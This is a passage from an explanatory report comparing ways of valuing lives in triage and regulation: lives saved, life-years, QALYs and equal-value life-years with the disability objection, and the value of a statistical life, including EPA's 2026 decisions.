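| Colorado | SOFA, chronic illness and age | 26.3 | 2,681 |
| SOFA alone | Exact score | 16.6 | 842 |
| New York | Three bands of SOFA scores | 13.1 | 409 |
| Maryland | SOFA bands, and illness likely to kill within a year | 8.5 | 423 |

Protocols that saved more lives also saved more life-years, except that the order of the New York and Maryland protocols was reversed by a tiny margin. Younger patients had longer to live and were more likely to survive. Of those under 25, 93% left hospital alive, compared with half of those over 85. A hospital aiming only to save the most lives would have picked the same protocol as one aiming only to save the most life-years.

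This result is about averages, and the two counts can still conflict for individual patients. Suppose an 80-year-old has a 60% chance of surviving on a ventilator and would then live eight years, while a 50-year-old has a 50% chance and would live 25. Treating the older patient saves more expected lives (0.6 versus 0.5), but treating the younger saves more expected life-years (12.5 versus 4.8). An AI system that scored each patient separately would encounter such pairs, however well the two counts agree overall. The simulation also ignored how long each patient needs the ventilator, which affects both counts. Savulescu notes that giving ventilators to patients who need them for two weeks instead of six saves three times as many people.

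The agreement in Rochester depended on younger patients being more likely to survive with treatment. But the risk that a safety measure reduces often rises with age, and then the measure can prevent more deaths among older people. *Combatting Covid-19* (2020) objects to a plan to allocate vaccines by years of life lost, arguing that maximising life-years is often the opposite of maximising lives. In the United States, Germany and South Korea, however, demographers found that vaccinating the oldest first against Covid-19 saved the most lives and the most life-years, because the risk of death rose with age faster than remaining life expectancy fell. *Optimal vaccination age varies across countries* (Pifarré i Arolas, Acosta and Myrskylä, 2021) examined 40 countries and found that this pattern did not hold in 12. In Peru, a vaccination saved the most life-years when given at about age 70.

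They add that risks caused by behaviour may vary with age differently from risks caused by frailty. Counting lives and counting life-years are therefore likely to conflict over road crashes, because the extra risk to older people that Goodall describes may be too small to offset their fewer remaining years.

### Forecasting how long people will live

To count lives, a system has to predict who will survive the present danger. To count life-years, it must also predict how long the survivors will live, which is much harder. *Structured Inequality, Uncertain Lifespans* (2026) tested how well machine learning could predict people's age at death from social and demographic data. The best model explained 1.3% of the variation, and most of its predictions fell between 76 and 82. Participants in the UK study *Should age matter in COVID-19 triage?* (2021) also doubted doctors' forecasts of how long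 patients would live. Medical records would presumably help with someone who has advanced cancer, but for a fairly healthy person a system may have little to base a prediction on except an average.

Errors in predicting how long each person will live may not matter much for a safety budget, because they largely cancel out over thousands of people if the group averages are right, but they don't cancel out when two patients need one ventilator. Leaving the forecast to a doctor's judgment also has risks. *Triage Procedures for Critical Care Resource Allocation During Scarcity* (2023) found three US states that gave lower priority to patients with severe underlying disease and a "poor long-term prognosis", and warns that such vague wording invites prejudice against disabled and older people.

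Even when the averages are accurate, a life-year rule puts disadvantaged groups at a further disadvantage, because their members tend to die earlier and have fewer years to gain at any given age. If a 50-year-old from a rich district can expect 32 more years and one from a poor district 24, the rule makes saving the first person worth a third more. Poverty has already reduced the second person's life expectancy, and the rule then reduces their chance of rescue because of it.

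Herington and colleagues used life-expectancy tables that differ by race. *Fairness and efficiency considerations in COVID-19 vaccine allocation strategies* (2023) instead used the same figures for every race, to avoid favouring already privileged groups. This choice accepts a less accurate forecast for a moral reason, as does leaving helmets out of a crash calculation. The remedy is partial, because a system that adjusts for chronic illness will still predict shorter lives for groups with more of it.

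A life-year rule can also help a disadvantaged group overall. In Rochester, Black patients on ventilators were 56 years old on average and Hispanic patients 53, compared with 64 for white patients. Ranking by age therefore gave ventilators to 60% of Black patients and 65% of Hispanic patients, but only 47% of white patients. A life-year rule hurts a group with a shorter life expectancy unless its members fall ill young enough to make up for it.

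Biased forecasts can also distort a count of lives. *Accuracy of the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment Score for In-Hospital Mortality* (2021) found that Black patients died less often than white patients with the same SOFA score, so a protocol based on the score would give them too low a priority. *Assessment of Disparities Associated With a Crisis Standards of Care Resource Allocation* (2021), a study of 1,127 patients in two US hospitals, found no significant link between race and priority scores based on short-term and longer-term survival. The two findings are compatible, because two groups can have the same average score even if the score overstates one group's risk of dying.

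One compromise is to count years only up to a limit, as the UK's liver scheme does by comparing survival over five years. The system then relies less on distant forecasts, and differences in life expectancy beyond the limit no longer affect anyone's priority. But the choice of limit can change which group comes first. A five-year limit gives the older group 50 life-years, the disabled group 30 and the younger group 25, the same order as counting lives. A 30-year limit gives the disabled group 180, the younger group 150 and the older group 100. The younger group comes first only if the limit is longer than 42 years.

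## Quality-adjusted life-years and the disability objection

Counting only life-years misses the benefit of a hip replacement, which relieves pain for years but rarely extends life. Health economists developed the quality-adjusted life-year, or QALY, to compare treatments that lengthen life with treatments that improve it. They multiply each year of life by a health score, where 1 is full health. Disability organisations object that this makes disabled people's lives count for less. US law restricts the measure for that reason, while England's health service relies on it.

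### How a QALY is built

The score usually begins with a questionnaire. The best known, the EQ-5D, covers five aspects of a person's health that day: mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain or discomfort, and anxiety or depression. The newer version, the EQ-5D-5L, offers five possible answers for each, so it can describe 3,125 states of health.

To turn a state into a number, researchers ask people, usually members of the public, how much life they would give up to avoid it. Stalmeier and Roudijk (2024), in *What Makes the Time Tradeoff Tick?*, illustrate this method, time trade-off, with life in a wheelchair. Suppose a respondent would be equally happy with ten years in a wheelchair or seven years in good health. The respondent is willing to give up three years, and the score is

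**years in good health ÷ years in the wheelchair = 7 ÷ 10 = 0.7.**

Someone who would give up six of the ten years would score the same state at 0.4, and a state that people consider worse than death scores below 0. There are too many states (3,125) to ask anyone about all of them, so researchers ask about a selection and estimate the rest with a statistical model. The full list of scores is called a value set. *New EQ-5D-5L value set for the UK* (Walker, 2026) describes one that was published in March 2026 and reflects the British population's current preferences.

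The calculation assumes that a person who would give up three years out of ten would also give up six out of twenty. The answers also depend on who is asked. In 19 of 23 studies that Stalmeier and Roudijk reviewed, people with advantages such as a job, stable housing or a longer education gave up fewer years. In all three studies that asked about euthanasia, supporters of euthanasia gave up more years. A value set therefore reflects people's attitudes to death as well as their opinion of life in a wheelchair.

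The last step is to multiply the score by time. A treatment that raises someone's score from 0.5 to 0.8 for ten years gains 3 QALYs, the same as one that adds three years in full health. A health service can then divide a treatment's extra cost by the QALYs gained. *Measuring the Budget Impact of Nondiscriminatory Cost-Effectiveness* (2025) gives an example in which a new drug is worth buying if each extra QALY costs less than $150,000.

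The disability-adjusted life-year, or DALY, measures loss instead of gain. It adds the years people lose by dying early to the years they live with an illness or disability, after multiplying the latter by a disability weight that runs from 0 for full health to 1 for death. Researchers use DALYs mainly to compare how much harm different diseases do across the world. The current weights come largely from surveys in which respondents read descriptions of two people and choose the healthier one, without being asked about giving up years of life. A disability weight of 0.4 has much the same effect as a health score of 0.6.

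For the three safety programmes, the QALYs gained are the life-years multiplied by the health score.

| Group | Life-years | Health score | QALYs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older | 100 | 1 | 100 |
| Younger | 225 | 1 | 225 |
| Disabled | 210 | 0.6 | 126 |

The order is the same as for life-years, but the disabled group is now 99 behind the younger group instead of 15. Its programme would have to avert 11 deaths to come first, whereas 7 would be enough if only life-years counted. Everyone in these two groups would live to 80 if saved, so the whole difference comes from the health score. But many disabilities also shorten life, as *Disability Discrimination and Patient-Sensitive Health-Related Quality of Life* points out, and then both the shorter life and the lower score reduce a disabled person's total.

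### Double jeopardy

Harris described a woman whom an accident leaves with a poor quality of life. When she later needs treatment to stay alive, her low score puts her behind other patients. In Harris's words, quoted in Andrade's *Ethical Shortcomings of QALY* (2024), "along come QALYs and finish her off". Critics call this double jeopardy, because the first misfortune becomes a reason for the second. *Does a patient's health potential affect the social valuation of health services?* explains it through health potential, the best health a patient can reach. If a permanent impairment limits someone to a quality weight of 0.6, ten more years of life count for at most 6 QALYs, even if the treatment works perfectly.

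Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a muscle-wasting disease that mostly affects boys, is an extreme example. *The Paradox of Life Extension with Traditional Cost-Effectiveness Analysis* uses scores from a model by the Institute for Clinical and Economic Review (ICER), a US non-profit that assesses drug prices. Patients score 0.73 in the early stage and 0.21 once they can no longer walk.

*Discriminatory Properties of the Quality-Adjusted Life Year-Based Cost-Effectiveness Analyses* compared what a health system should pay for a treatment for patients who can still walk and for patients who can't, assuming it delays progression and death equally in both groups. At $150,000 per QALY, the justified price was 98% lower for patients who can't walk. At $100,000 per QALY, treating them wasn't worthwhile even if the drug was free. At that rate, an extra year of life with a quality score of 0.21 is worth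 $21,000, so keeping a patient alive counts as a net loss in the model if their other care for that year costs more.

*The Paradox of Life Extension* found that a treatment that slowed the disease and delayed death could be rated less valuable than one that only slowed the disease. Three of its authors work for Sarepta, which makes drugs for Duchenne and would benefit from higher prices, but the arithmetic is easy to check. The low quality-of-life score and the cost of care both contribute to the result.

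Defenders of QALYs can borrow Chappell's argument about life-years. If a year in full health is a bigger benefit than a year at a quality weight of 0.6, then saving the healthier person does more good, and this doesn't imply that the other person matters less. Andrade appeals to the veil of ignorance, John Rawls's idea of choosing rules without knowing who you will be. Anyone could become disabled, so Andrade thinks people behind the veil would make sure disabled people got proper care.

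But the veil of ignorance can also support QALYs. Suppose someone has an equal chance of being either of two patients, one in full health and one with a disability scored at 0.6, and a hospital can give only one of them ten more years. Saving the healthy patient is worth 5 QALYs to this person on average, and saving the disabled patient is worth 3. If the scores match the person's preferences, the person should prefer a rule that saves the healthy patient.

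The weakest step in this defence is the move from comparisons within one life to comparisons between people. A respondent who would give up three years of life to avoid needing a wheelchair is weighing health against time in their own life, which doesn't show that a wheelchair user has less to lose by dying than somebody else does. Harsanyi's theorem has the same gap. QALYs fill it with the assumption that a year of full health is worth the same to everyone and that death is equally bad for everyone, so a year in any health state between the two counts for less than a year of full health. A person who has been disabled from birth might reasonably reply that their life is all they have, as it is for everyone else. One could consistently use health scores to choose between two treatments for the same patient but refuse to use them to decide which of two patients to save.

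### Who sets the scores

*Disability and Health State Utility Values* cites a review that found most QALY calculations use scores from the general population, and compares this to interviewing a majority about the experiences of a minority. The Disability Rights Education & Defense Fund, a US legal advocacy group, makes a similar complaint in *Pharmaceutical Analyses Based on the QALY Violate Disability Nondiscrimination Law* (2021). It argues that disabled people typically have a far higher quality of life than others imagine, and that the public often confuses disability with poor health.

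The difference in ratings doesn't by itself show who is right. People who live with a disability know much more about it, but some may also have lowered their expectations. There is also a case for asking the public, since taxpayers fund public health care and most of them don't know which conditions they will have.

Using disabled people's own ratings would solve only part of the problem. *Consideration of the limitations of cost-effectiveness analysis for severe-rare disease drugs* notes that patients' higher ratings make their disease look milder and its treatment less valuable. If the people in the disabled group rated their health at 0.9 instead of 0.6, the safety programme would gain 189 QALYs instead of 126. But a treatment that restored one of them to full health for 35 years would be worth only 3.5 QALYs instead of 14. The Partnership to Improve Patient Care (PIPC), a US coalition,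 warns that disabled people with good support could find it very hard to show that a treatment helps them.

The questionnaire can have the same effect. As *Drug Cost-Effectiveness Assessments Require Standards for Rigor and Inclusion* points out, the EQ-5D asks whether people can perform their "usual activities". Someone whose illness has restricted their life for years may have no trouble with the few things they usually do. They could score close to the maximum, which leaves almost no room for a treatment to raise their score.

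### Whether QALYs disadvantage disabled people overall

In Managed Healthcare Executive's *Tufts' Joshua Cohen Talks About Quality-Adjusted Life Years*, Cohen responds to the charge that QALYs are discriminatory by saying that they measure the value of restoring people to health. A treatment that raises a disabled person's score from 0.6 to 0.9 for 35 years gains 10.5 QALYs but no life-years. Someone already in full health can't gain anything from it. If a health service stopped measuring quality of life, such treatments would be harder to justify, and disabled people would be among those who lost most.

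A recent study supports this reply. ISPOR's *New Study Sheds Light on QALY and Disability Debate* (2026) announced in September that it had found no evidence that QALYs inherently disadvantage disabled people. (ISPOR is a professional society for health economists, and *Value in Health* is its journal.) The study itself, by Ma, Neumann and colleagues (2026), in *Do QALY-based CEAs discriminate against disabled patients?*, first appeared in April. (A CEA is a cost-effectiveness analysis.)

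The researchers began with five hypothetical scenarios in which treatments had different effects on the health scores or survival of disabled and non-disabled patients. Which group gained more QALYs depended on how much each group's scores and survival changed, and the researchers saw no systematic bias. They then searched a registry of published cost-effectiveness analyses for studies of rheumatoid arthritis, type 2 diabetes and chronic kidney disease. In 9 of the 11 they examined, the results favored the disabled patients, who gained more QALYs, gained them at a lower cost per QALY, or had a treatment that both worked better and saved money.

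Eleven analyses of three diseases are a small sample, and Ma and colleagues limit their conclusion to the scenarios and diseases they examined. These diseases often cause the disability, so treating them can reduce it or stop it from getting worse. Double jeopardy concerns a different case, in which someone with a permanent disability needs their life saved from something else. The study is good evidence against the claim that QALYs count against disabled people in general, but not against the objection about saving lives. It also doesn't resolve DREDF's complaint about who sets the scores, because the published analyses take their scores as given.

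A favourable average can also hide losses to particular people. Suppose nine treatments each gain 2 more QALYs for disabled patients than for others, while a tenth, which saves lives, gains 4 fewer. Disabled patients are 1.4 QALYs ahead on average, but this doesn't help those who need the tenth treatment. PIPC's *It Is Time to Let Go of the QALY's Legacy of Discrimination* argues that QALYs reward treatments for making disabled people's bodies more like those of non-disabled people, which favours people with some disabilities over people with others. *Cost-Effectiveness and the Distinction Between Quantitative and Qualitative Disability Discrimination* defines indirect discrimination as imposing disadvantages on a group that are out of proportion to the benefits for others. Whether QALYs do this depends partly on whether the group is all disabled people or only those whose condition can't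 improve.

The disability objection matters more for an AI system that ranks patients than for an agency that assesses drugs. When an agency approves a drug because of its average benefit, a disabled patient who needs the drug can get it like anyone else. A system that calculated QALYs for each patient would use a disabled patient's lower quality-of-life score every time that patient and someone else needed the same bed.

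A system can also disadvantage disabled people without using QALYs. The US health department's rule *Nondiscrimination on the Basis of Disability in Programs or Activities* (2024) discusses the SOFA score, which many hospitals planned to use to ration ventilators. Part of that score rates brain injury by whether patients can speak intelligibly and move when told to. Some people with autism or cerebral palsy can't do these things even when they are well, so the score can exaggerate their risk of dying. A designer could correct this forecasting error without deciding what a year of disabled life is worth. Under the rule, hospitals may have to adjust such tools for disabled patients.

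### Equal-value life-years and health years in total

Valuing every life saved equally is the obvious response to the disability objection, but it leads to the QALY trap, which John, Millum and Wasserman try to escape in *How to Allocate Scarce Health Resources Without Discriminating Against People with Disabilities*. Suppose Maya has a disability, Tom is in full health, and both will die without treatment but live ten more years with it. If we value their lives equally, saving Maya is worth as much as saving Tom. Now suppose a better treatment would save Maya and also cure her disability. She would then be as well off as Tom, so this treatment should also be worth as much as saving Tom. But that implies that curing her disability adds no value, which can't be right.

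Equal-value life-years still produce part of this result. Each year of added life counts as 1 whatever the person's health, while improvements during the years the person would have lived anyway count as they do in QALYs. Health years in total avoid the result by counting length and quality separately. They count each added year as 1 and then add any improvement in health over the whole longer life. The National Council on Disability, a US federal agency, has reviewed both measures as alternatives to QALYs.

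The table compares three treatments. Two are for a patient with five years left to live and a health score of 0.5, and the third is for somebody in full health.

| Treatment | QALYs | Equal-value life-years | Health years in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five more years, with health staying at 0.5 | 2.5 | 5 | 5 |
| Five more years, with health rising to 0.8 throughout | 5.5 | 6.5 | 8 |
| Five more years for somebody in full health | 5 | 5 | 5 |

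Both repairs count five more years equally for the disabled and the healthy patient. In the example of the three safety programmes, either repair brings the disabled group's total back to 210, which still ranks below the younger group's, as it does on a plain count of life-years.

Equal-value life-years exclude any gain in quality during the added years. If one drug would give a dying patient ten years in constant pain, with a quality score of 0.3, and another would give ten years in good health, with a score of 0.9, both are worth ten equal-value life-years. A system that used this measure alone would choose the cheaper drug. ICER reduces the problem by also reporting QALYs, according to ISPOR's *Measuring Value*.

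Health years in total would distinguish the two drugs, but it would count Maya's treatment for 40% more than Tom's, even though both patients would die without treatment and have ten healthy years with it. Saving Tom for ten years is worth 10, while saving Maya and curing her is worth 14 if her score would otherwise stay at 0.6. Some people might welcome that as priority for someone who has had a harder life, but giving her an explicit weight would be a clearer way to do it.

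Both repairs can also lead a system to recommend treatments that patients would refuse. Suppose someone has ten years left at a quality score of 0.5, and an operation would give them fifteen years at 0.3. The operation would reduce their QALYs from 5 to 4.5, but it would gain 3 equal-value life-years (five added years minus 0.2 for each of the original ten) and 2 health years in total (five added years minus 0.2 for each of the fifteen). If the scores match the patient's own preferences, the patient would refuse the operation. A system that used either repair could therefore choose an option that is worse for everyone it affects, which violates the Pareto principle behind Harsanyi's theorem.

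*Measuring the Budget Impact of Nondiscriminatory Cost-Effectiveness* describes another method, GRACE, which raises the amount a health service will pay for each unit of benefit when patients are already disabled. It multiplies the usual limit by a factor that starts at 1 for healthy people and rises with disability. A factor of 1.67 would just cancel a health score of 0.6. In the general formula, the health score remains part of the size of the harm and a welfare weight offsets it, as can also happen in prioritarian formulas. Lippert-Rasmussen argues that weighting QALYs for age or disability doesn't avoid the conflict between cost-effectiveness and non-discrimination. *Bubbles under the Wallpaper* argues more broadly that every way of setting priorities has at least one of four unpalatable consequences, one of which is favouring healthy people when saving lives.

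Equal-value life-years have not satisfied all the critics either. PIPC accepts that they partly solve the problem with life extension, if insurers use them, but says they still undervalue improvements in quality of life. DREDF's *ICER Analyses Based on the QALY Violate Disability Nondiscrimination Law* (2021) argues that using QALYs is illegal even alongside equal-value life-years. By contrast, Families USA (2024), a consumer health group, asked the government to state clearly that equal-value life-years were allowed, so that officials could use them to set fair drug prices.

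Equal-value life-years seem the better measure for a system that has to choose whose life to save, because the quality gains they leave out are usually small compared with the difference between living and dying. QALYs are better for choosing among treatments that mainly affect quality of life. The choice is harder when one budget has to cover both lifesaving and quality-of-life treatments, because the QALY trap means that either measure will have some drawback.

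### Legal limits in the United States and practice in England

The main federal restriction is section 1182, which the Affordable Care Act of 2010 added to the Social Security Act. The Social Security Administration publishes it as *Limitations on Certain Uses of Comparative Clinical Effectiveness Research*. The section bars the health secretary from using a cost per QALY, or any similar measure that discounts a life because of disability, as a threshold for coverage or payment in Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older and some disabled people. It also bars a research institute that the Affordable Care Act created from using such a threshold to decide what care is cost-effective or recommended.

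Another part of the section bars Medicare from using the institute's research on how well treatments work in a way that treats extending the life of an elderly, disabled or terminally ill person as less valuable. Medicare may still compare how effectively different treatments extend life for people of a given age or disability. These rules don't bind private insurers, and ISPOR notes that some of them use ICER's reports to decide coverage and negotiate prices. In February 2024 the House of Representatives passed a broader ban, but it didn't become law. Doctor and Lakdawalla (2024) called for an alternative to QALYs in *How To Advance The Debate Over QALYs*, a response to critics who thought the bill could harm disabled people.

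The 2024 rule under section 504 of the Rehabilitation Act, which forbids disability discrimination in federally funded programmes, reaches much further than Medicare. It applies to organisations that receive money from the health department, including most hospitals. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Value assessment methods* (2024) forbids them to use "any measure, assessment, or tool that discounts the value of life extension" because of disability in order to deny someone a service or give them an unequal opportunity to get it. This includes tools that they use under a contract or licence, so a hospital couldn't avoid the rule by buying an AI system from another company. (Laws written specifically for AI decision tools are a separate matter.)

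A hospital system that multiplied a disabled patient's remaining years by 0.6 when allocating ventilators would very probably break this rule, but using equal-value life-years would not, at least as the rule is written. The rule doesn't mention age-based discounts or prohibit scoring improvements in quality of life.

The 2024 rule's provision on value assessment, section 84.57, appears to be intact, although a federal court struck down other parts of the rule on September 23, 2026. The case, *Texas v. Kennedy*, concerned the duty to serve disabled people in the community instead of in institutions. LeadingAge's *Integration Mandate Provisions Vacated from HHS' Section 504 Regulation* (2026) lists the provisions the court removed, and section 84.57 is not among them. DREDF's *National Disability Organizations Condemn the Federal Government's Abandonment of Its Commitment* (2026) condemns the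 order but confirms that it leaves the rest of the rule in place.

In England, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) uses the cost per QALY to advise the health service on which treatments to fund. For years its usual limit was between £20,000 and £30,000 per QALY, and in December 2025 the UK government announced a rise to between £25,000 and £35,000. NICE also multiplies QALYs from treating the most severe conditions by 1.2 or 1.7. Copenhagen Economics' *QALY use in selected OECD countries* (2026) reports that Denmark requires QALYs as standard and that Japan uses them to adjust drug prices, while Germany has no preferred method.

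The National Council on Disability's *Quality Adjusted Life Years* (2019) raised concerns about access to life-saving medicines in countries that rely on QALYs. ICER replied that the report treated any price set by a drug company with a monopoly as fair, and that these countries pay far less for their drugs. Both points can be true, since a limit on what a health service will pay per QALY helps it negotiate lower prices but leaves patients without the drug if the company won't lower its price.

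The choice of measure can decide whether a programme is funded. Suppose the disabled group's programme were a medical treatment costing £4 million. It would cost about £31,700 per QALY, which is inside NICE's new range, where approval is uncertain. It would cost about £19,000 per equal-value life-year, well below that range.

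## Putting a money value on mortality risk

NICE limits what a health service will pay for a year of good health. Agencies that regulate roads, consumer products and pollution more often put a price on the risk of death, using the value of a statistical life (VSL). This lets them compare safety with anything else that costs money. It can also make richer people's safety count for more, unless the agency uses the same value for everyone.

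### From a small payment to a large number

Suppose 10,000 people would each pay up to $1,300 to cut their own risk of death this year by 1 in 10,000. Dividing the payment by the change in risk gives

**VSL = $1,300 ÷ (1/10,000) = $13 million.**

Between them they would pay $13 million, and on average one fewer of them would die.

Economists estimate such payments from people's behaviour and from surveys. *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits* (Hubbell and Krupnick, 2026) gives the examples of choosing a safer occupation and paying more for a safer car. Wage-risk studies compare pay across jobs with different death rates, adjusting for things like education and experience. If one of two otherwise similar jobs pays $1,300 more a year and kills an extra 1 in 10,000 workers a year, the workers who take it accept $13 million per expected extra death.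 This assumes that they know the risk and could have found safer work. Someone with few options may accept danger for little extra pay, and the studies leave out children and retired people.

Surveys can include everyone, but the payments are hypothetical, and people often offer similar amounts for very different reductions in risk. Someone who would pay $100 to reduce their risk of death by 1 in 10,000, and also $100 to reduce it by 1 in 100,000, has a VSL of $1 million by the first answer and $10 million by the second.

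Other surveys ask about public spending. *Is the value of a life or life-year saved context specific?* (Mortimer and Segal, 2008) asked Australians to choose between pairs of health programmes that would save 10 to 40 lives a year and cost between A$500,000 and A$10 million. The respondents' choices show how much more public money they would want a government to spend to save one more life, which may differ from what they would pay for their own safety.

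A VSL of $13 million summarises how people trade money against small risks of death. It doesn't mean that anyone would accept $13 million to die, or could pay that much to avoid certain death. It also doesn't measure a person's worth to others or set the compensation for a death.

### Official values

The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), in the version that took effect on March 20, 2026, sets the value of a statistical life at $14.2 million for analyses in 2025 dollars, up from $9.1 million for 2012. The department raises the figure each year for inflation and growth in real incomes, using a method from 2013. Other agencies also use the figure. In *Best Practices for the Treatment of a Statistical Life* (2024), Houser and Sunstein told economists at the Department of Homeland Security that their department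 used the transport figure, then $12.5 million.

Australia's Office of Impact Analysis, which oversees the federal government's assessments of new policies, has recommended a much lower value of A$5.7 million in 2024 dollars. Income differences explain only part of such gaps, because countries also rely on different studies. Hubbell and Krupnick cite an OECD review that compared 277 studies from 49 countries.

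At $14.2 million per death averted, the three safety programmes are worth $142 million for the older group, $85.2 million for the disabled group and $71 million for the younger group. Any uniform value ranks the programmes in the same order as a count of lives saved. An agency can also use the VSL to judge whether a programme is worth its cost. If the older group's programme cost $150 million, an agency using this figure would reject it, even though it saves the most lives.

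### When the value rises with income

Richer people will usually pay more for the same reduction in risk. In the simplest model, a person's value of a statistical life (VSL) is the benefit of staying alive divided by the benefit of having one more dollar. If one person has twice the income of another and benefits half as much from an extra dollar, the richer person's VSL is twice as high, even if both have equally good lives and equally want to keep them.

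Suppose VSL rises in exact proportion to income. People in the younger group earn three times as much as those in the older group, and people in the disabled group earn half as much. Measured in units of the older group's value, the programmes score:

- Older: 10 × 1 = 10
- Younger: 5 × 3 = 15
- Disabled: 6 × 0.5 = 3

The younger group moves from last to first, and the disabled group falls to last. A weaker link with income can also change the order. If VSL rose with the square root of income, the older group would be first again with a score of 10, followed by the younger group with 8.7, and the disabled group would still be last with 4.2.

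The transport department's *Guidance on Treatment of the Economic Value of a Statistical Life* (Trottenberg and Rivkin, 2013) raises the value of a statistical life by 1% for every 1% rise in real incomes. But it applies a single national value in any given year, whatever the age or income of the people a measure protects.

Using one average VSL is practical because a road or a pollution limit protects people with many different incomes, but the main reason for using it is fairness. An individual's VSL reflects what they can afford as well as what they want, so a government that used individual VSLs to allocate public money would give the poorest people the least protection.

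The case for individual values is better when people have to pay for their own protection. Someone with half the average income might be willing to pay $710 for a risk reduction that is worth $1,420 at the official value. A regulation that provided this reduction but added $1,000 to the price of something they had to buy would pass the agency's test and leave them worse off by their own judgement. This argument doesn't apply to the three programmes, because one budget pays for all of them. Weights that offset income, which the next section covers, are another way to deal with the problem.

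An AI system could stop using the average value for mortality risk without anyone intending it. If developers trained it on what customers pay for safety features, it could infer that people in rich districts value safety more, when they may just have more money.

### Older people and children

In one set of estimates for the Bush administration's Clear Skies proposal on air pollution, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) valued preventing a death at 37% less if the person was 70 or over. Many of the people whom cleaner air would save were elderly, so the discount greatly reduced the estimated benefits. Critics called it the "senior death discount". In May 2003 Christine Todd Whitman, who ran the EPA, announced that the agency would stop using it, and later that year the White House budget office told agencies not to adjust the value of a statistical life for age.

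The discount would not have changed the ranking of the three programmes, because the older group's score would have fallen from 10 to 6.3, still just above the disabled group's 6. But it would have signalled to older people that the government valued their safety less, and the evidence for the discount was weak. Older people have fewer years to lose, but they may also have more savings and fewer other uses for the money, so their willingness to pay needn't fall in proportion to their life expectancy.

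In 2024 the Consumer Product Safety Commission doubled the value of a statistical life (VSL) for children. The economist W. Kip Viscusi, a leading researcher on VSL, objected that there was "no sound rationale" for the commission's approach, according to a notice in the Federal Register (2026). In February 2026 the commission returned to one value for all ages.

Valuing children's safety more has some public support. Mortimer and Segal's respondents gave programmes for young children the highest priority and those for older people the lowest, although most respondents were at least 50. But a preference about public spending is not evidence of what anyone would pay to reduce a child's risk. An agency that wanted to follow that preference would do better to give children's safety an explicit weight.

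### A value for each life-year

The main alternative is to price each year of life gained instead of each death averted. The simplest way is to divide the VSL by the number of years an average person has left. With 40 years left, a VSL of $14.2 million gives $355,000 per life-year. Most analysts discount later years, which raises the value of each year because the same total is divided by fewer discounted years. Australia's guidance recommends A$245,000 per life-year, close to what its VSL would give with 40 years left and a 3% discount rate.

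A uniform value per life-year ranks the programmes in the same order as a count of life-years, unless discounting is applied. Scores in the table's first two columns are in units of the older group's VSL, and those in the last two are in life-years.

| Group | Same VSL for everyone | VSL proportional to income | Life-years | Life-years discounted at 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older | 10 | 10 | 100 | 85 |
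| Younger | 5 | 15 | 225 | 123 |
| Disabled | 6 | 3 | 210 | 129 |

Discounting at 3% moves the disabled group into first place, because much of the younger group's advantage lies more than 35 years in the future. Any rate from about 1.6% to 8.7% has this effect, and at higher rates the older group comes first. An engineer might take the discount rate from a finance manual without realising that it determines which group gets the programme.

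A constant value per life-year also revives the 2003 dispute in a stronger form. Under this method, without discounting, saving a 75-year-old with 10 years left is worth 78% less than saving a 35-year-old with 45 years left. The difference that caused the outcry in 2003 was 37%. White House guidance from that year allows agencies to report values per life-year but tells them to use a higher value for older people, which offsets part of the gap between old and young.

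### EPA's decision to stop pricing pollution deaths

In January 2026, EPA stopped putting a money value on the health benefits of cutting fine particles and ozone. It made the change in a rule on new combustion turbines, which many power plants use. Turbines emit nitrogen oxides, which help form both pollutants in the air. According to Hubbell and Krupnick, preventing deaths from these two pollutants had accounted for most of the estimated benefits of all federal regulation in recent decades.

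In its economic analysis of the rule, EPA (2026) says it made the decision because the estimates were uncertain and, it thinks, gave the public a "false sense of precision". It objects to using one national figure for the benefit of each ton of pollution avoided, because the harm depends on local weather and on how many people live nearby. It also doubts estimates of the harm from pollution in air that already meets federal standards. EPA will still count tons of emissions, but will not put a money value on their effects "until the Agency is confident enough in the modeling".

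Business groups had wanted a change for years. According to the law firm Bracewell (2026), they argued that the government gave too much weight to fine particles when it set limits on other pollutants, such as mercury. An EPA spokesperson told ABC News (2026) that not monetising the health impact doesn't mean ignoring it.

Hubbell and Krupnick, of the research institute Resources for the Future, reject each of EPA's reasons. Hubbell led the EPA team that developed the agency's software for estimating these benefits, so he is defending his own work, but he also knows the methods well. They point out that EPA had long published ranges and sensitivity tests alongside its central estimates. Expert reviews have repeatedly found that fine particles cause early deaths, and have found no evidence that the federal standard is a safe level. Hubbell and Krupnick also argue that an analysis should count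 all of a rule's effects, intended or not, such as the reduction in fine particles from some mercury rules.

Their best point is that EPA treats costs and benefits differently. Forecasts of compliance costs are also uncertain, but the agency still puts them in dollars. EPA is right that a national average per ton can be badly wrong for a particular place, but that is a reason to model places separately or publish a wider range, rather than leave the benefit out of the total, which has the same effect as valuing it at zero.

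EPA's turbine rule tightens some emission limits but loosens one for large, efficient turbines that run less than half the time. These burn less fuel but emit more nitrogen oxides than the turbines they would replace. EPA estimates that the rule as a whole will save $33.8 million by 2032 if companies build few of these turbines, and $87 million if they build more. Adding up its yearly emission figures gives a total cut of 765 tons in the first case and an increase of 220 tons in the second. EPA acknowledges the harm in words, which a human official can take into account, but an AI system that maximised the dollar total would choose the case with more of these turbines.

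Pricing the harm probably wouldn't have reversed this decision. E&E News' *EPA drops consideration of life-saving impacts from air pollution rule* reports that EPA's stricter 2024 proposal had estimated health benefits of up to $670 million, and Utility Dive reports that it would have cut emissions by 2,659 tons a year by 2032. Even if all $670 million came from that one year's cut, each ton would be worth about $250,000. An extra 220 tons would then do about $55 million of harm, less than the $87 million saved.

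The omission matters more for larger rules. On September 14, 2026, EPA repealed most of its 2024 limits on greenhouse gases from power plants. The limits also affected other pollutants. EPA (2026) put the savings from the repeal at up to $310 billion. In its analysis of the proposed repeal, which the advocacy group Environmental Defense Fund publicised in *Trump EPA Analysis* (2025), the agency had forecast up to 1,100 extra deaths from fine particles and 120 from ozone in 2035 alone. In November 2026, Resources for the Future's *Losing the Endangerment Finding* estimated that the lost health benefits were worth more than twice the savings. Hubbell co-wrote it with two others, and its figures depend on the modelling that EPA now distrusts. But even if the true value were half the estimate, pricing the deaths would cancel out the savings.

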